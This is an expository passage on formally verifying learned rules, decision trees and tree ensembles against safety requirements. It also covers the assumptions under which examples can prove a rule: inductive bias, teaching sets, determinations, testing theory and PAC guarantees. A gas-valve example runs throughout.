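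Suppose a second tank holds a poisonous gas and has the same three inputs as the valve advisor's tank. Its owners forbid releasing gas while the pressure is high, and this prohibition is the requirement s. A learner takes a log of the operators' decisions as input and returns the rule "if valve_ok and not high_pressure, then release".

The rule as it stands does not entail s. Read as a statement, it is true in a situation where the pressure is high and someone releases gas for an unrelated reason. But s is about what the system recommends, and the system recommends release only when a rule concludes it. That has to be a premise too. Since there is only one such rule, release requires both of its conditions, and the proof is short:

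1. not release, or not high_pressure (release requires the rule's second condition)
2. release (from the negation of s)
3. high_pressure (from the negation of s)
4. not high_pressure (from 1 and 2)
5. the empty clause (from 3 and 4)

None of these lines comes from the log, so the proof would be the same even if the operators had filled it in carelessly or someone had invented every entry. Bugs in the learning program don't affect the proof either, because the proof starts from the rule the program produced. As with a rule written by a person, the proof still assumes that the engine runs the rule correctly and that high_pressure reflects the real pressure.

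Suppose the learner had returned the simpler rule "if valve_ok, then release". With the same kind of premise, release requires only valve_ok, so the solver finds no contradiction and returns a situation in which valve_ok, high_pressure and release are all true. An engineer can run the rule on the first two facts and confirm that it violates the requirement.

### Adding the requirement to the background knowledge

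Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, suggest having the learner itself guarantee that the learned rules satisfy a requirement s, by writing s in logic and adding it to B. They call a set of learned rules weakly consistent if it does not contradict B, and strongly consistent if it does not contradict B and the positive examples together.

The simpler rule for the poisonous tank shows that consistency is too weak a test. This rule, H, is "if valve_ok, then release", and B contains s, which forbids release under high pressure. B and H are consistent because both are true when the valve works, the pressure is normal and the system recommends release. If every logged case is at normal pressure, H can also be consistent with the examples, so a learner may return it. But when the inputs are valve_ok and high_pressure, an engine running H recommends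 release and violates s.

The rule H is the clause "not valve_ok, or release", and the requirement s is the clause "not release, or not high_pressure". Resolving the two gives "not valve_ok, or not high_pressure". So the rule and the requirement can both hold only if the valve never works while the pressure is high, and nothing about the tank guarantees that.

B and H together entail s only because B already contains s. This entailment does not show that the rules would produce advice that satisfies s if nobody had assumed it. To show that, a check must establish that the facts the engine derives satisfy s for every permitted input. Tests for incompatible advice must cover every permitted input for the same reason. An engine could also enforce s while it runs by refusing any advice that violates it, but then the protection comes from the engine, and someone has to decide what the operator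 should see instead.

One way to make the suggestion work is to alternate between learning and checking. When the solver finds an input that leads to a forbidden release, the engineers add "release" for that input to the negative examples and run the learner again. The next rule set cannot then release on that input. Only four of the tank's eight inputs have high pressure, so after at most four corrections a complete learner either returns a safe rule set or establishes that no rule set in its space fits all the examples.

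The other way is to remove unsafe rules from the hypothesis space in advance. Popper lets users write constraints on the rule sets it may generate. The version that Cropper and Morel describe cannot learn rules with "not", so the engineers could supply normal_pressure as an input. They could then exclude every rule that concludes release without requiring normal_pressure. Every remaining rule set satisfies s, provided the system never records normal_pressure and high_pressure together. Leech and colleagues warn that customising the hypothesis space heavily comes close to writing the solution by hand and may exclude good rules.

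### Learned rules compared with neural networks

Leech and colleagues made their suggestion in a wider comparison of inductive logic programming and neural networks. They conclude that rules have several advantages where safety matters. Users can state requirements in the same language as the rules, control which rules the learner may consider, read the result, and edit it by adding or removing a clause. A large neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, so people usually impose requirements on it by penalising violations during training. This makes violations less likely but does not rule them out.

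Logic programs have less of a theoretical advantage in verification than one might expect. Leech and colleagues report that checking a model against a specification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. For logic programs in general, the problem is harder still, because entailment is undecidable. However, Leech and colleagues describe the check as often easy in practice for specifications written in Datalog. It is done by running resolution on the learned rules together with the negation of the specification.

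Proof is also possible for some specifications beyond Datalog, such as those in the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment, where no formula uses functions and every "there is" comes before every "for all". It can then take double-exponential time, because replacing the variables with individuals can produce exponentially many formulas, and solving those can take time exponential in their number. For neural networks, Leech and colleagues put the limit at thousands of nodes for methods that always reach an answer, and at about 100,000 for methods that may fail to reach one.

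When a requirement is given as examples, learners that tolerate errors in the examples favour rules that meet it but don't guarantee it. Probabilistic learners can return rules that contradict the background knowledge B. An incomplete learner may miss a solution that exists. Some requirements are very hard to write in logic, especially those involving images or human values. Changing a single example from positive to negative can produce completely different rules, so engineers have to repeat every proof after retraining.

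Inductive logic programming works only where the data are already symbolic, and Leech and colleagues found that it performed far worse than neural networks on almost all tasks. Systems that combined the two tended to lose the properties that made rules attractive. Leech and colleagues therefore propose a more modest use, in which a learner turns examples of safe behaviour into readable rules, people check and correct them, and the result becomes a specification for another system. For this use, the proofs matter less than whether people can judge the rules by reading them.

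### Decision trees as controllers

Much of the practical work on verifying learned rules concerns decision trees, which are widely used and can be learned from numbers as well as symbols. A decision tree consists of questions, such as whether the pressure is above 5, and each answer leads to another question or to a final result. Every path from the first question to a result is an if-then rule. Exactly one path applies to any input, so a single tree cannot leave an input without a result or produce incompatible results, although the result can still be wrong.

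*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) verifies decision trees instead of neural networks. Its method, VIPER, trains a neural network on a control task, then trains a tree to imitate it. VIPER gives most weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm, which keeps the tree small. For one version of the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes, whereas an earlier method needed 7,967 to play equally well.

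Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a bouncing ball in play. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that achieved the maximum score in tests. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree would never lose, using the invariant that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. They gave the negation of this invariant to Z3, an SMT solver, which found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

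Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a node that chose a safer action in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game instead of the tree. With either fix, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the controller never loses. The tree's examples had come from a network that also played perfectly in tests. Z3's counterexample did not affect that network, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether other counterexamples did.

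They could not attempt such a proof for the 769-node tree because they had no mathematical model of that version of the game. Instead they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five game positions. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison is rough because the tool was checking a different network from the one the tree had imitated.

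A proof about such a tree applies only to the tree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) turned networks that coordinate several robots into trees and verified the trees. They had to use random simulations to check whether the results carried over to the original networks, and the simulated results differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is good statistical evidence, but the proof covers the robots' behavior only if the tree controls them.

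The most recent work uses failed proofs to improve the controller. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with all the permitted starting states, represented as boxes in the state space. At each step, the method divides the boxes along the tree's questions, so that each piece has a single action, and calculates where that action leads. If a piece reaches a forbidden state, the method traces it back several steps to an earlier region and trains the tree further, starting half of the practice runs from that region.

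On a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Earlier proofs for trees on this task, including one by Bastani and colleagues, covered 10 steps. In another task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

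The pole experiment also shows that a high score does not prove a tree is safe. Several trees scored close to the maximum, but König and colleagues could not verify any of them for all 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped after 27. The pole does not necessarily fall at step 28, because the calculated boxes can be larger than the set of states the cart can reach. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a failed proof may be a false alarm.

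### Combining many trees

Most applications of decision trees combine many of them, because a single tree tends to follow its examples too closely. A random forest averages the results of trees trained on different parts of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both are harder to read than a single tree, and harder to verify because any path through one tree may combine with any path through another. B trees of depth d can have up to 2^(dB) combinations of paths, or 2^200 for 20 trees of depth 10.

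But many of these combinations are impossible. If one path requires x to be at most 0 and another requires it to be above 5, no input follows both. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE, a tool that discards such combinations as early as it can. The tests used models of 20 or 25 trees, with depths from 5 to 20, that predict from six inputs whether two vehicles will collide. For each test case, VoTE determined whether changing the inputs by up to 5 per cent could change the prediction.

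Checking all the test cases took between one second and 42 minutes, depending on the model. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added random variations to the training data to make the models more stable, the largest random forest took almost 15 hours to check. Accuracy was a poor guide to stability. The most accurate random forest trained on the original data was right in 94.5 per cent of the test cases, but its prediction was provably stable in only 29.6 per cent.

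The method did much worse on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. With so many inputs, the trees seldom test the same ones, so most combinations are possible. VoTE could list all the possible combinations for four trees, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani abandoned the attempt with five after 72 hours. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version that roughly estimates the output for a region of inputs and divides the region only if that estimate is inconclusive. Model size remains the main obstacle. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and the time grew exponentially with size.

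Stability is a modest requirement, since a prediction can be stable and wrong. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked requirements that come from the subject itself. During an earthquake, wet ground can lose its strength and slide sideways towards a river bank or other open edge. Kumar trained models to predict where this happens, using records of 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. They had to meet four requirements:

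- If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, do not predict sliding.
- Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- If a site is more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge and the shaking is below 0.35 g, do not predict sliding.
- Under the same conditions, if the ground is also almost flat, do not predict sliding.

To test the third requirement, the solver searches for a site more than 2.5 kilometres from an edge, with shaking below 0.35 g, where the model predicts sliding. The trees divide all possible sites into a finite number of boxes, each with a constant score, so the solver always reaches an answer. A gradient-boosted model that classified 82.5 per cent of sites correctly violated all four requirements.

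The examples could hardly have prevented this, because only four of the recorded sites met the conditions of the third requirement and only one met those of the fourth. None of them had slid, but so few examples have little influence on a model trained on thousands. The solver's answer does not depend on how many examples fall in a region, so it can expose faults where examples are scarce and a test on recorded sites is least likely to reveal them.

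Repairing the models made them less accurate. Kumar could meet the second requirement by forcing predictions never to fall as shaking increased, but the resulting model was right for only 69.3 per cent of sites and still broke requirements that combine several conditions. A model of another type, restricted in all four of its inputs, met three requirements and was right for 67.2 per cent of sites. None of the 33 versions that Kumar tried both met all four requirements and was right for more than 80 per cent of sites. This does not show that the requirements are false, because the restrictions apply to the whole model, including the regions where it was already predicting well.

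### Where the requirements are silent

Kumar notes that a model could meet all four requirements and still be wrong. A model that gives every site the same low risk, and so never predicts sliding, meets them all. It would be right for the 58 per cent of recorded sites where the ground stayed in place and wrong for every site where the ground slid.

The same thing happens with the poisonous tank, where the possible policies can be counted. Its three yes/no inputs give eight cases, and a system can recommend release or not in each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible policies. The ban on release under high pressure settles four cases and leaves four open, so 16 policies satisfy it, and a proof of the requirement applies equally to all of them. They include one that always releases gas at normal pressure, even when the valve is broken, and one that never releases any.

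More requirements would reduce that number. A requirement for every case would leave a single policy, but the owners would then have written the rules themselves and would not need a learner. People use learners because they cannot state the right answer for every case. Kumar's requirements cover extreme conditions, where engineers are confident of the answer. For the ordinary sites in between, only the examples provide evidence that a model is right.

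## Assumptions under which examples prove a rule

Each correctly labelled example settles only its own case. Suppose a rule for when to open a valve has three yes/no inputs. As with the poisonous tank, there are eight cases and 256 possible rules. If an operator labels four of the cases correctly, 16 rules still fit. For each unlabelled case, eight of those rules give yes and eight give no, so the examples prove neither answer.

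David Hume pointed out in 1739 that an argument from observed cases to unobserved ones needs the premise that the two are alike, and that experience can support this premise only through another argument of the same kind. Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, accepts that this problem has no solution and asks what else a person must know for an induction to be reasonable. A traveller meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian, and concludes that all Italians speak it. When she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Each conclusion would rest on one positive instance and no negative ones, so the difference comes from what she already knew about countries, languages and names.

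The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, use the same kind of count to compare learning programs. Averaged over the 16 rules that fit, any way of guessing the four open cases gets two of them right. A sophisticated learner, the same learner with all its guesses reversed, and a coin flip therefore do equally well on average. But this average gives the 16 rules equal weight, and nobody has a reason to think that they are equally likely for real tanks. Learning is still possible, but a learner can beat chance on unseen cases only if its assumptions suit the target rule, the correct rule that the examples are supposed to illustrate.

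### Inductive bias as a premise

In 1980 Tom Mitchell used "bias" to mean whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over another when both fit the examples. In a survey of research on bias, Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines how it searches among them.

Mitchell's later definition treats the bias as a set of missing premises. *Inductive Bias* (2021), a set of study notes, gives it in symbols. Let D be a set of cases with the labels that the target rule gives them, and let L(x, D) be the answer that the learner L gives for a case x after training on D. The inductive bias of L is any minimal set of assumptions A such that, for every target rule, every D and every x:

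A ∧ D ∧ x ⊢ L(x, D)

The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove what is on its right from what is on its left, so the learner's answers are certain if A is true. The definition also assumes that the labels are correct, because the labels in D come from the target rule.

The candidate-elimination algorithm, one of Mitchell's learners, keeps every rule in its hypothesis space that fits the examples. Riddle (1999) gives its bias as the assumption that the target rule is in that space. Since the target rule also fits the examples, it is among the rules kept. If all of these rules give yes for a new case, the correct answer must be yes. If they give different answers, neither answer is proved, and a cautious learner gives none.

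Other learners choose among the rules that fit the examples. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, describes ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. In his illustration, 14 Saturday mornings are labelled suitable or unsuitable for some activity. Four attributes (outlook, temperature, humidity and wind) allow 36 kinds of morning, which leaves 22 unlabelled, so more than four million rules fit. ID3 first splits the mornings by the attribute that gives the most information about the label, here outlook, and then does the same on each branch. The result is a small tree in which, for example, every overcast morning is suitable.

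ID3's answers follow from the examples only if we also assume that the tree it builds is the right one. Quinlan prefers simple trees because, he argues, they are more likely to capture structure in the problem. That is plausible, but it only makes a simple tree more likely to be right. Simplicity also depends on the chosen attributes. A rule that needs a large tree may need only one question after an engineer supplies a better attribute.

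It is also hard to see what evidence could count against ID3's preference. A new example can refute a particular tree, but ID3 then builds another, because some tree fits any consistent set of labels. Certainty requires stronger assumptions, and there are several kinds.

### Covering every case

If the examples include every possible case with the right label, any rule that fits them all is right everywhere. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Shuttle Landing Control* (1988), a table from the Space Shuttle programme, comes close to this. Its 15 rows give advice on whether to land the shuttle automatically or by hand. The six attributes are the craft's stability (2 values), the size (4) and sign (2) of an error, the direction (2) and strength (4) of the wind, and visibility (2), so there are 256 possible cases.

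Fifteen rows can cover so many cases because some entries are marked "don't care". The dataset's documentation, *Space Shuttle Autolanding Domain* (1988), reports 26 such entries. One row recommends automatic landing whenever there is no visibility, whatever the other five values are, and so covers 128 cases. Another recommends manual control whenever there is visibility but the craft is not stable, which covers 64 more. The other 13 rows cover 61 of the remaining 64.

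R Documentation's *Space Shuttle Autolander Problem* describes the same table written out in full, with 253 cases for training and three for testing. In those three, the craft is stable, there is visibility, the error is negative and of the size coded MM, and the headwind is light, medium or strong. Eight rules agree with every row of the original table and differ only on these cases. The neighbouring cases don't settle which rule is right, because the advice is manual control with a tailwind but automatic landing with a positive error and a light or medium headwind. The expanded version gives manual control for all three, but that doesn't follow from the original 15 rows.

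The table is also less like a set of observations than it looks. The row with five "don't care" entries is already a general rule, which someone on NASA's design team believed. It covers 128 cases of landing without visibility, though nobody observed 128 such landings. Learning from such rows mainly reorganises what people have stated, and the coverage is only as reliable as those statements.

Even a full table of examples proves a rule only on the further assumption that the listed attributes determine the right answer. Quinlan calls attributes inadequate if two training examples have the same values for all of them but different labels. If the right action also depended on the tank's temperature, which is not one of the valve advisor's inputs, labels for all eight combinations of inputs would not determine what to do. A log that records one combination twice with different actions shows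 that the inputs are inadequate, but a log with exactly one entry for each combination cannot show this.

Muggleton and De Raedt describe a version of inductive logic programming that assumes the database is complete, meaning that it lists every individual and every true basic fact. The learner outputs only rules that hold throughout the database. From a database in which Luc is male, Lieve is female and both are human, it can conclude that every human is male or female and that nobody is both. They call this "induction by deduction" because the rules follow logically if the database is complete. Applying them to people outside the database still requires induction.

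Chess endgames come closest to meeting all these conditions, because there are finitely many positions and the rules of the game fix the right label for each. ID3 grew out of a challenge from the AI researcher Donald Michie to decide from features of the position whether the side with a king and knight, playing against a king and rook, will lose within a fixed number of moves. ID3 builds a tree from a random part of the training set and tests it on the rest. If the tree makes errors, ID3 adds some of the misclassified examples to that part and builds a new tree, repeating this until a tree classifies the whole set correctly. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for sets of up to 30,000 objects. The part used for building can be small, since any certainty comes from the final test. If the training set contains every description that can arise in the endgame, and the attributes are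 adequate, the tree is right for every position.

With many attributes, nobody can list all the combinations by hand. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, divided the chess endgame of king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one square from promotion, into nine sub-problems with fewer than seven attributes each. Six yes/no attributes have only 64 combinations, few enough for an expert to examine. The resulting rules were readable and correctly classified positions that players of international master standard found difficult.

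The labels need checking too. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, worked on king and two bishops against king and queen, an endgame with about a hundred million positions. They had a database of the correct results from the computer scientist Ken Thompson, but the only way they knew to validate it was to build another from scratch and compare the two. Moving their software to a different make of computer exposed discrepancies that took five months to sort out.

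A proof can replace the second database. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd built databases whose contents follow logically from the rules of chess. The method starts from the checkmates and works backwards, finding the positions won in one move, then two, and so on. It has to allow for captures, which lead to endgames with fewer pieces. With two rooks against a lone king, no new wins appear after seven moves, but the search must continue to 16 because a capture can leave one rook, and winning with one rook can take that long.

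In chess, one can prove that the labels are right and check by enumeration that the list is complete and the attributes are adequate. For the shuttle, one can check only that the rows cover the combinations. One cannot prove from the table that automatic landing is the right choice in fog, because that depends on facts about spacecraft.

### A target rule from a known hypothesis space

Far fewer examples are enough if the form of the target rule is known. Suppose the right rule for open_valve is a conjunction, meaning it requires some inputs to be true and others to be false, and ignores the rest. Each of the three inputs can be treated in three ways, which gives 27 conjunctions. Adding the rule "never open" makes 28 possible rules.

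Write each case as three digits for high_pressure, valve_ok and sensor_fault, so that 110 means high pressure, a working valve and no sensor fault. Four correctly labelled examples then leave only one rule:

1. 110 is yes. The rule is not "never open", and it cannot require normal pressure, a broken valve or a sensor fault. It can still require or ignore each of high_pressure, valve_ok and not sensor_fault, so eight conjunctions remain.
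2. 010 is no. This case differs from 110 only in pressure, so the rule must require high_pressure. Four remain.
3. 100 is no. This case differs from 110 only in the valve, so the rule must require valve_ok. Two remain.
4. 111 is no. This case differs from 110 only in the sensor, so the rule must require that sensor_fault be false. One remains.

The rule is "high_pressure and valve_ok and not sensor_fault", which is R1 after one of the repairs suggested earlier. It also gives "no" for the four unlabelled cases. This deduction is as strict as any proof by resolution, but it needs both premises, that the target is a conjunction and that the labels are correct. Without the first, 16 rules would remain. With a single wrong label, an equally strict deduction could have led to the wrong rule.

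The choice of examples matters as much as their number. Suppose the operator had instead labelled the other four cases, 000, 001, 011 and 101, which are all no. Eight of the 28 rules would remain. They include "never open" and four rules that each open the valve in a different one of the unlabelled cases and in no other case, so the learner could not be sure of the answer in any unlabelled case.

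Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied teaching sets in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that no other rule in the hypothesis space fits. The four examples 110, 010, 100 and 111 are a teaching set, and all four are needed. Without 010, the rule "valve_ok and not sensor_fault" would also fit. With thirty inputs, a conjunction that mentions them all needs only 31 examples out of more than a billion possible cases. But "never open" needs all eight cases even with three inputs, because for each case there is a conjunction that opens the valve in that case alone.

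A teacher who can choose a perfect teaching set probably already knows the rule and could write it down. The method is more useful with experts who can judge cases but cannot state their rules, which Michie and Hayes-Michie considered the normal situation for complex skills. A program can find the teaching set for these experts by searching for a case on which two of the remaining rules disagree, asking the expert to label it, and repeating this until one rule is left. The proof still assumes that the target rule is in the hypothesis space.

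Knowledge of how the decision is made could justify that assumption. If three relay contacts wired in series control the valve, current flows only when all three are closed, so the control rule is a conjunction whichever input each contact responds to. A checklist on which every item must be satisfied is also a conjunction. Without such knowledge, people often assume conjunctions because they are easy to learn, but ease of learning is not evidence about the tank. Russell makes a similar complaint about the candidate-elimination approach, which treats the last surviving rule as true although nobody has explained what the restriction on the rule language implies about the world or given a reason to believe it.

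Examples can refute the assumption that the target is a conjunction. Suppose that, after the four examples in the derivation, someone correctly labels 001 as yes. This case differs from 110 in every input, so the only conjunction that gives yes for both is the one that always opens the valve, and that contradicts the other three examples. No conjunction fits all five, so the assumption is false. But proving the assumption from examples alone generally requires labeling every case, and those labels determine the target without the assumption.

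If the hypothesis space is infinite, a learner may settle on the target rule, but an observer generally cannot tell when it has done so. E. Mark Gold, in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), considered a learner that receives an endless series of examples and makes a new guess after each. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It can do this by listing the possible rules in a fixed order and always guessing the first that fits the examples so far. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the target, and if every case eventually appears, each of them fails at some point, so the learner eventually reaches the target and keeps it.

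Gold also proved that some sets of rules cannot be identified from positive examples alone. Suppose the possible rules are "up to k restarts are safe", for every whole number k, and "any number of restarts is safe". If the true limit is five and the learner settles on "any number", no record of a safe restart can correct it. A learner that always guesses the largest number seen so far will find the limit if there is one, but will otherwise keep changing its guess forever.

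### Determinations

One example can settle many cases if one property is known to fix another. Russell and his colleague Todd Davies called such a premise a determination. Nationality determines language, for example, if any two people with the same nationality speak the same language. For relief valves, the model might determine the opening pressure:

1. Any two valves of the same model open at the same pressure (determination).
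2. This valve is a model K, and it opens at 8 bar (example).
3. Every model K valve opens at 8 bar (from 1 and 2).

Neither premise is enough alone, because the determination does not specify the pressure for any model and the example concerns only one valve. Together they imply the pressure for every valve of that model, including those not yet made. With twenty models on the market, testing one valve of each would establish the pressure for all valves of those models.

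Russell found premises of this kind, which in effect turn an induction into a deduction, by running resolution backwards. His program started from the clause for a rule, such as "not P, or Q", and generated sets of clauses that would yield it in one resolution step. The simplest clause had 20 such predecessors, and each of those had around 350 on average, so Russell picked out the promising ones by hand.

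Russell argued that a premise can support a rule only if it has evidence from outside the cases the rule covers. One of his examples is the premise that all cars in Japan drive on the same side of the road. Given this premise, seeing one car there is enough to establish which side. But any observation in Japan that supports the premise is also an observation of the rule itself. People believe the premise because of what they know about other countries. Similarly, an engineer who has tested many valves of each of forty other models, and found every model uniform, has some reason to expect model K to be uniform before testing any of its valves.

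Two valves of the same model that open at different pressures would refute the determination. A log with one test per model is enough for the deduction but can never refute the determination, so an engineer who also wants to test that premise has to repeat tests on the same model. Quinlan's adequacy is also a determination, in which all the attributes together fix the label, so only examples with the same combination of attribute values can refute it.

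Many determinations are false. The type of a jewel does not determine its colour, because diamonds come in several colours. For such cases, Russell proposed the weaker premise that if n jewels of one type all have the same colour, then every jewel of that type has that colour. From this premise and n green emeralds, it follows that all emeralds are green. Sapphires, rubies and amethysts support the premise, and diamonds do not refute it, because n diamonds are unlikely to all have the same colour.

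Russell uses this weaker premise against a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green when observed before tomorrow and blue when observed later. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so the examples and the form of the rule cannot explain why the second is reasonable. But we can also define a colour that is green until 1972 and blue afterwards. Emeralds seen before 1972 all had that colour, and later ones did not. If such colours are allowed, the premise about jewels and colours has counterexamples, so it no longer supports the conclusion that emeralds are grue.

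This gives the assumption more support but does not remove it. The premise about jewels is itself an induction from jewels, and a still broader regularity may support it. Russell admits that the series must end in a simple induction that nothing further supports. But that induction can be about something much more general than the valve or the emerald, for which there is much more evidence.

### Explanation-based learning

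Explanation-based learning uses the strongest premise, a theory from which the rule already follows. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli described the method in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986). The learner receives a theory of the subject, one example and a description of the terms the rule may use. It proves from the theory that the example has the property of interest, then keeps only the conditions that the proof used.

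Their main illustration is about stacking. According to the theory, an object is safe to stack on another if it is lighter, an object's weight is its volume times its density, and an end table weighs 5 units. In the example, a red box with volume 1 and density 0.1 stands on an end table:

1. The box weighs 1 × 0.1, or 0.1.
2. The table weighs 5, so the box is lighter.
3. The box is therefore safe to stack on the table.

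Replacing the particular objects and numbers with variables gives the rule "anything whose volume times density is below 5 is safe to stack on an end table". The proof does not use colour, so the rule does not mention it.

The example contributes no evidence for the rule. Anyone with enough time could have derived the rule from the theory without seeing a box, and Russell notes that the method does not logically require an instance. The example directs attention to one of the many rules that the theory entails, perhaps one that will often be useful. Finding that rule can save a system a great deal of repeated reasoning, but it does not make the system's conclusions any more likely to be true.

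A determination assumes less than the theory needed for explanation, so the example contributes more to the proof. To derive by explanation that Italians speak Italian, a system would need a theory that predicts a nation's vocabulary and grammar from other facts about it, and no such theory exists. If the system instead assumes that nationality determines language, it can prove the rule after hearing one Italian speak.

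The theory itself needs justification. Its claims about weight, volume and density are well supported, but its assumption about the end table is weak. If someone places a box weighing 4 units on a flimsy table weighing 2, the rule counts the stack as safe although the box is heavier than the table. Such an observation refutes the theory, but a learner that only collects explanations may never make it, so the learner also has to compare its conclusions with new cases.

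### The same premises in software testing

Software testers have the same problem, because they run a program on some inputs and want to conclude that it works on the rest. According to Preece, early expert system projects raised the question of what counts as an adequate set of test cases, and researchers were still investigating it in the 1990s. Several theories of testing answer it by stating the assumptions under which a finite number of successful tests would be a proof.

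In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart published *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, the first influential account of when tests can prove a program correct. It considers criteria for choosing tests, such as "include at least one case for every rule". A criterion is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all succeed or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies it fails. If a criterion has both properties, a single successful test set that satisfies it proves the program correct, because an error would make at least one such set fail (by validity) and therefore all of them (by reliability).

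The rule "if valve_ok, then open_valve", which a learner drew earlier from forty high-pressure cases, shows that a criterion can have one property without the other. Suppose the right rule also requires high pressure. Under the criterion "test only at high pressure", every test set succeeds, so the criterion is reliable, but none reveals the error, so it is not valid. The criterion "test any one case" is valid, because the case 010 reveals the error, but not reliable, because 110 does not.

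Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has errors but no permitted test set reveals any, so all the test sets succeed and the criterion is reliable. Whether a criterion is reliable or valid also depends on the program's errors, which the tester doesn't know, and may change when an error is corrected. Only a criterion that requires testing every input is both reliable and valid for every program. Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem is sound, but it gives little practical help because showing that its premises hold is about as hard as showing that the program is correct.

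In *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing* (1982), Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin considered an assumption closer to a hypothesis space, that a correct program exists in the neighbourhood of the one under test. The neighbourhood is a set of programs that differ from that program in limited ways. Under this assumption, the program is correct if it passes every test and each neighbour that behaves differently from it would fail at least one. Such tests form a teaching set. If the neighbourhood consists of the 28 rules about the valve, the tests required are exactly the cases 110, 010, 100 and 111.

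The usual argument for this premise is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right. This argument is reasonable when a condition is mistyped, but much less so when the programmer misunderstood a requirement. Budd and Angluin also linked finding such tests to deciding whether two programs always behave alike, which no algorithm can do in general.

In *Software Testing Based on Formal Specifications* (1991), Gilles Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre start from a test set, usually infinite, that contains every instance of the specification, and make it smaller by adding hypotheses. A uniformity hypothesis states that if the program is right for one input in a group, it is right for the whole group. A regularity hypothesis states that if the program is right for every input up to a certain size, it is right for larger ones too. Because these hypotheses are part of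 the test plan, testers can see what they have assumed in order to leave out each test.

A regularity hypothesis resembles mathematical induction, except that it assumes without proof the harder part, which is that correctness at one size carries over to the next. The rule base that counts in binary shows that this assumption can be false, since it passes every test for loops shorter than its own. Further tests can refute the hypothesis only if they reach the size at which the rules first fail.

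Uniformity, the assumption that a program handles either every input in a group correctly or none of them, has the same form as Russell's premise about cars in Japan. Testers can sometimes prove it, because they have the program's text. Suppose the valve program uses the pressure only to compare it with 8 bar, and the specification requires the valve to open at any pressure above 8 bar. The program and the specification both treat all pressures above 8 bar alike, so one successful test at 9 bar proves that the program is correct for all of them.

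Only half of that argument can be made for learned rules. The text of the rule shows that it gives the same advice at 9 bar and at 15. But if the only evidence for the right action is that an operator opened the valve at 9 bar, neither the rule nor the example shows that opening it would also be right at 15, where the rush of gas might burst the pipe downstream. Someone who knows the pipe has to supply that premise.

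## What random sampling guarantees

The four examples that settled the valve rule were carefully chosen. An operator's log contains whatever cases happened to come up, and with many inputs it will miss most of the possible ones. Random cases can still support a conclusion, though not a certain one. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) illustrates this with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. If the marbles are of ten types in unknown proportions, Valiant's formula gives a better than 99 per cent chance that, after 2,921 random draws, the types not yet drawn make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Any type the sample missed is therefore almost certainly rare and will seldom turn up in later draws.

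Valiant applied this idea to learning rules in propositional logic, the logic of rules without variables. He started there partly because the most famous expert systems, MYCIN and the chemistry program DENDRAL, used essentially nothing stronger.

### The guarantee and its premises

Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard definition. The error of a learned rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target rule on a new random case. A learner has a PAC guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it returns has an error of at most ε. The user chooses ε and δ, and smaller values require more examples. The simplest version of the guarantee has four premises:

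- Each example is an independent random draw from one distribution of cases.
- The cases on which people later use the rule come from the same distribution.
- Every example has the label that the target rule gives it.
- The target rule is in the hypothesis space, which was fixed before anyone looked at the examples.

The guarantee holds for any distribution, even an unknown one. It also requires the examples to be independent, which is easy to overlook. A recorder that stores the tank's state every second produces thousands of entries a day, but they are not independent, because each is nearly a copy of the one before.

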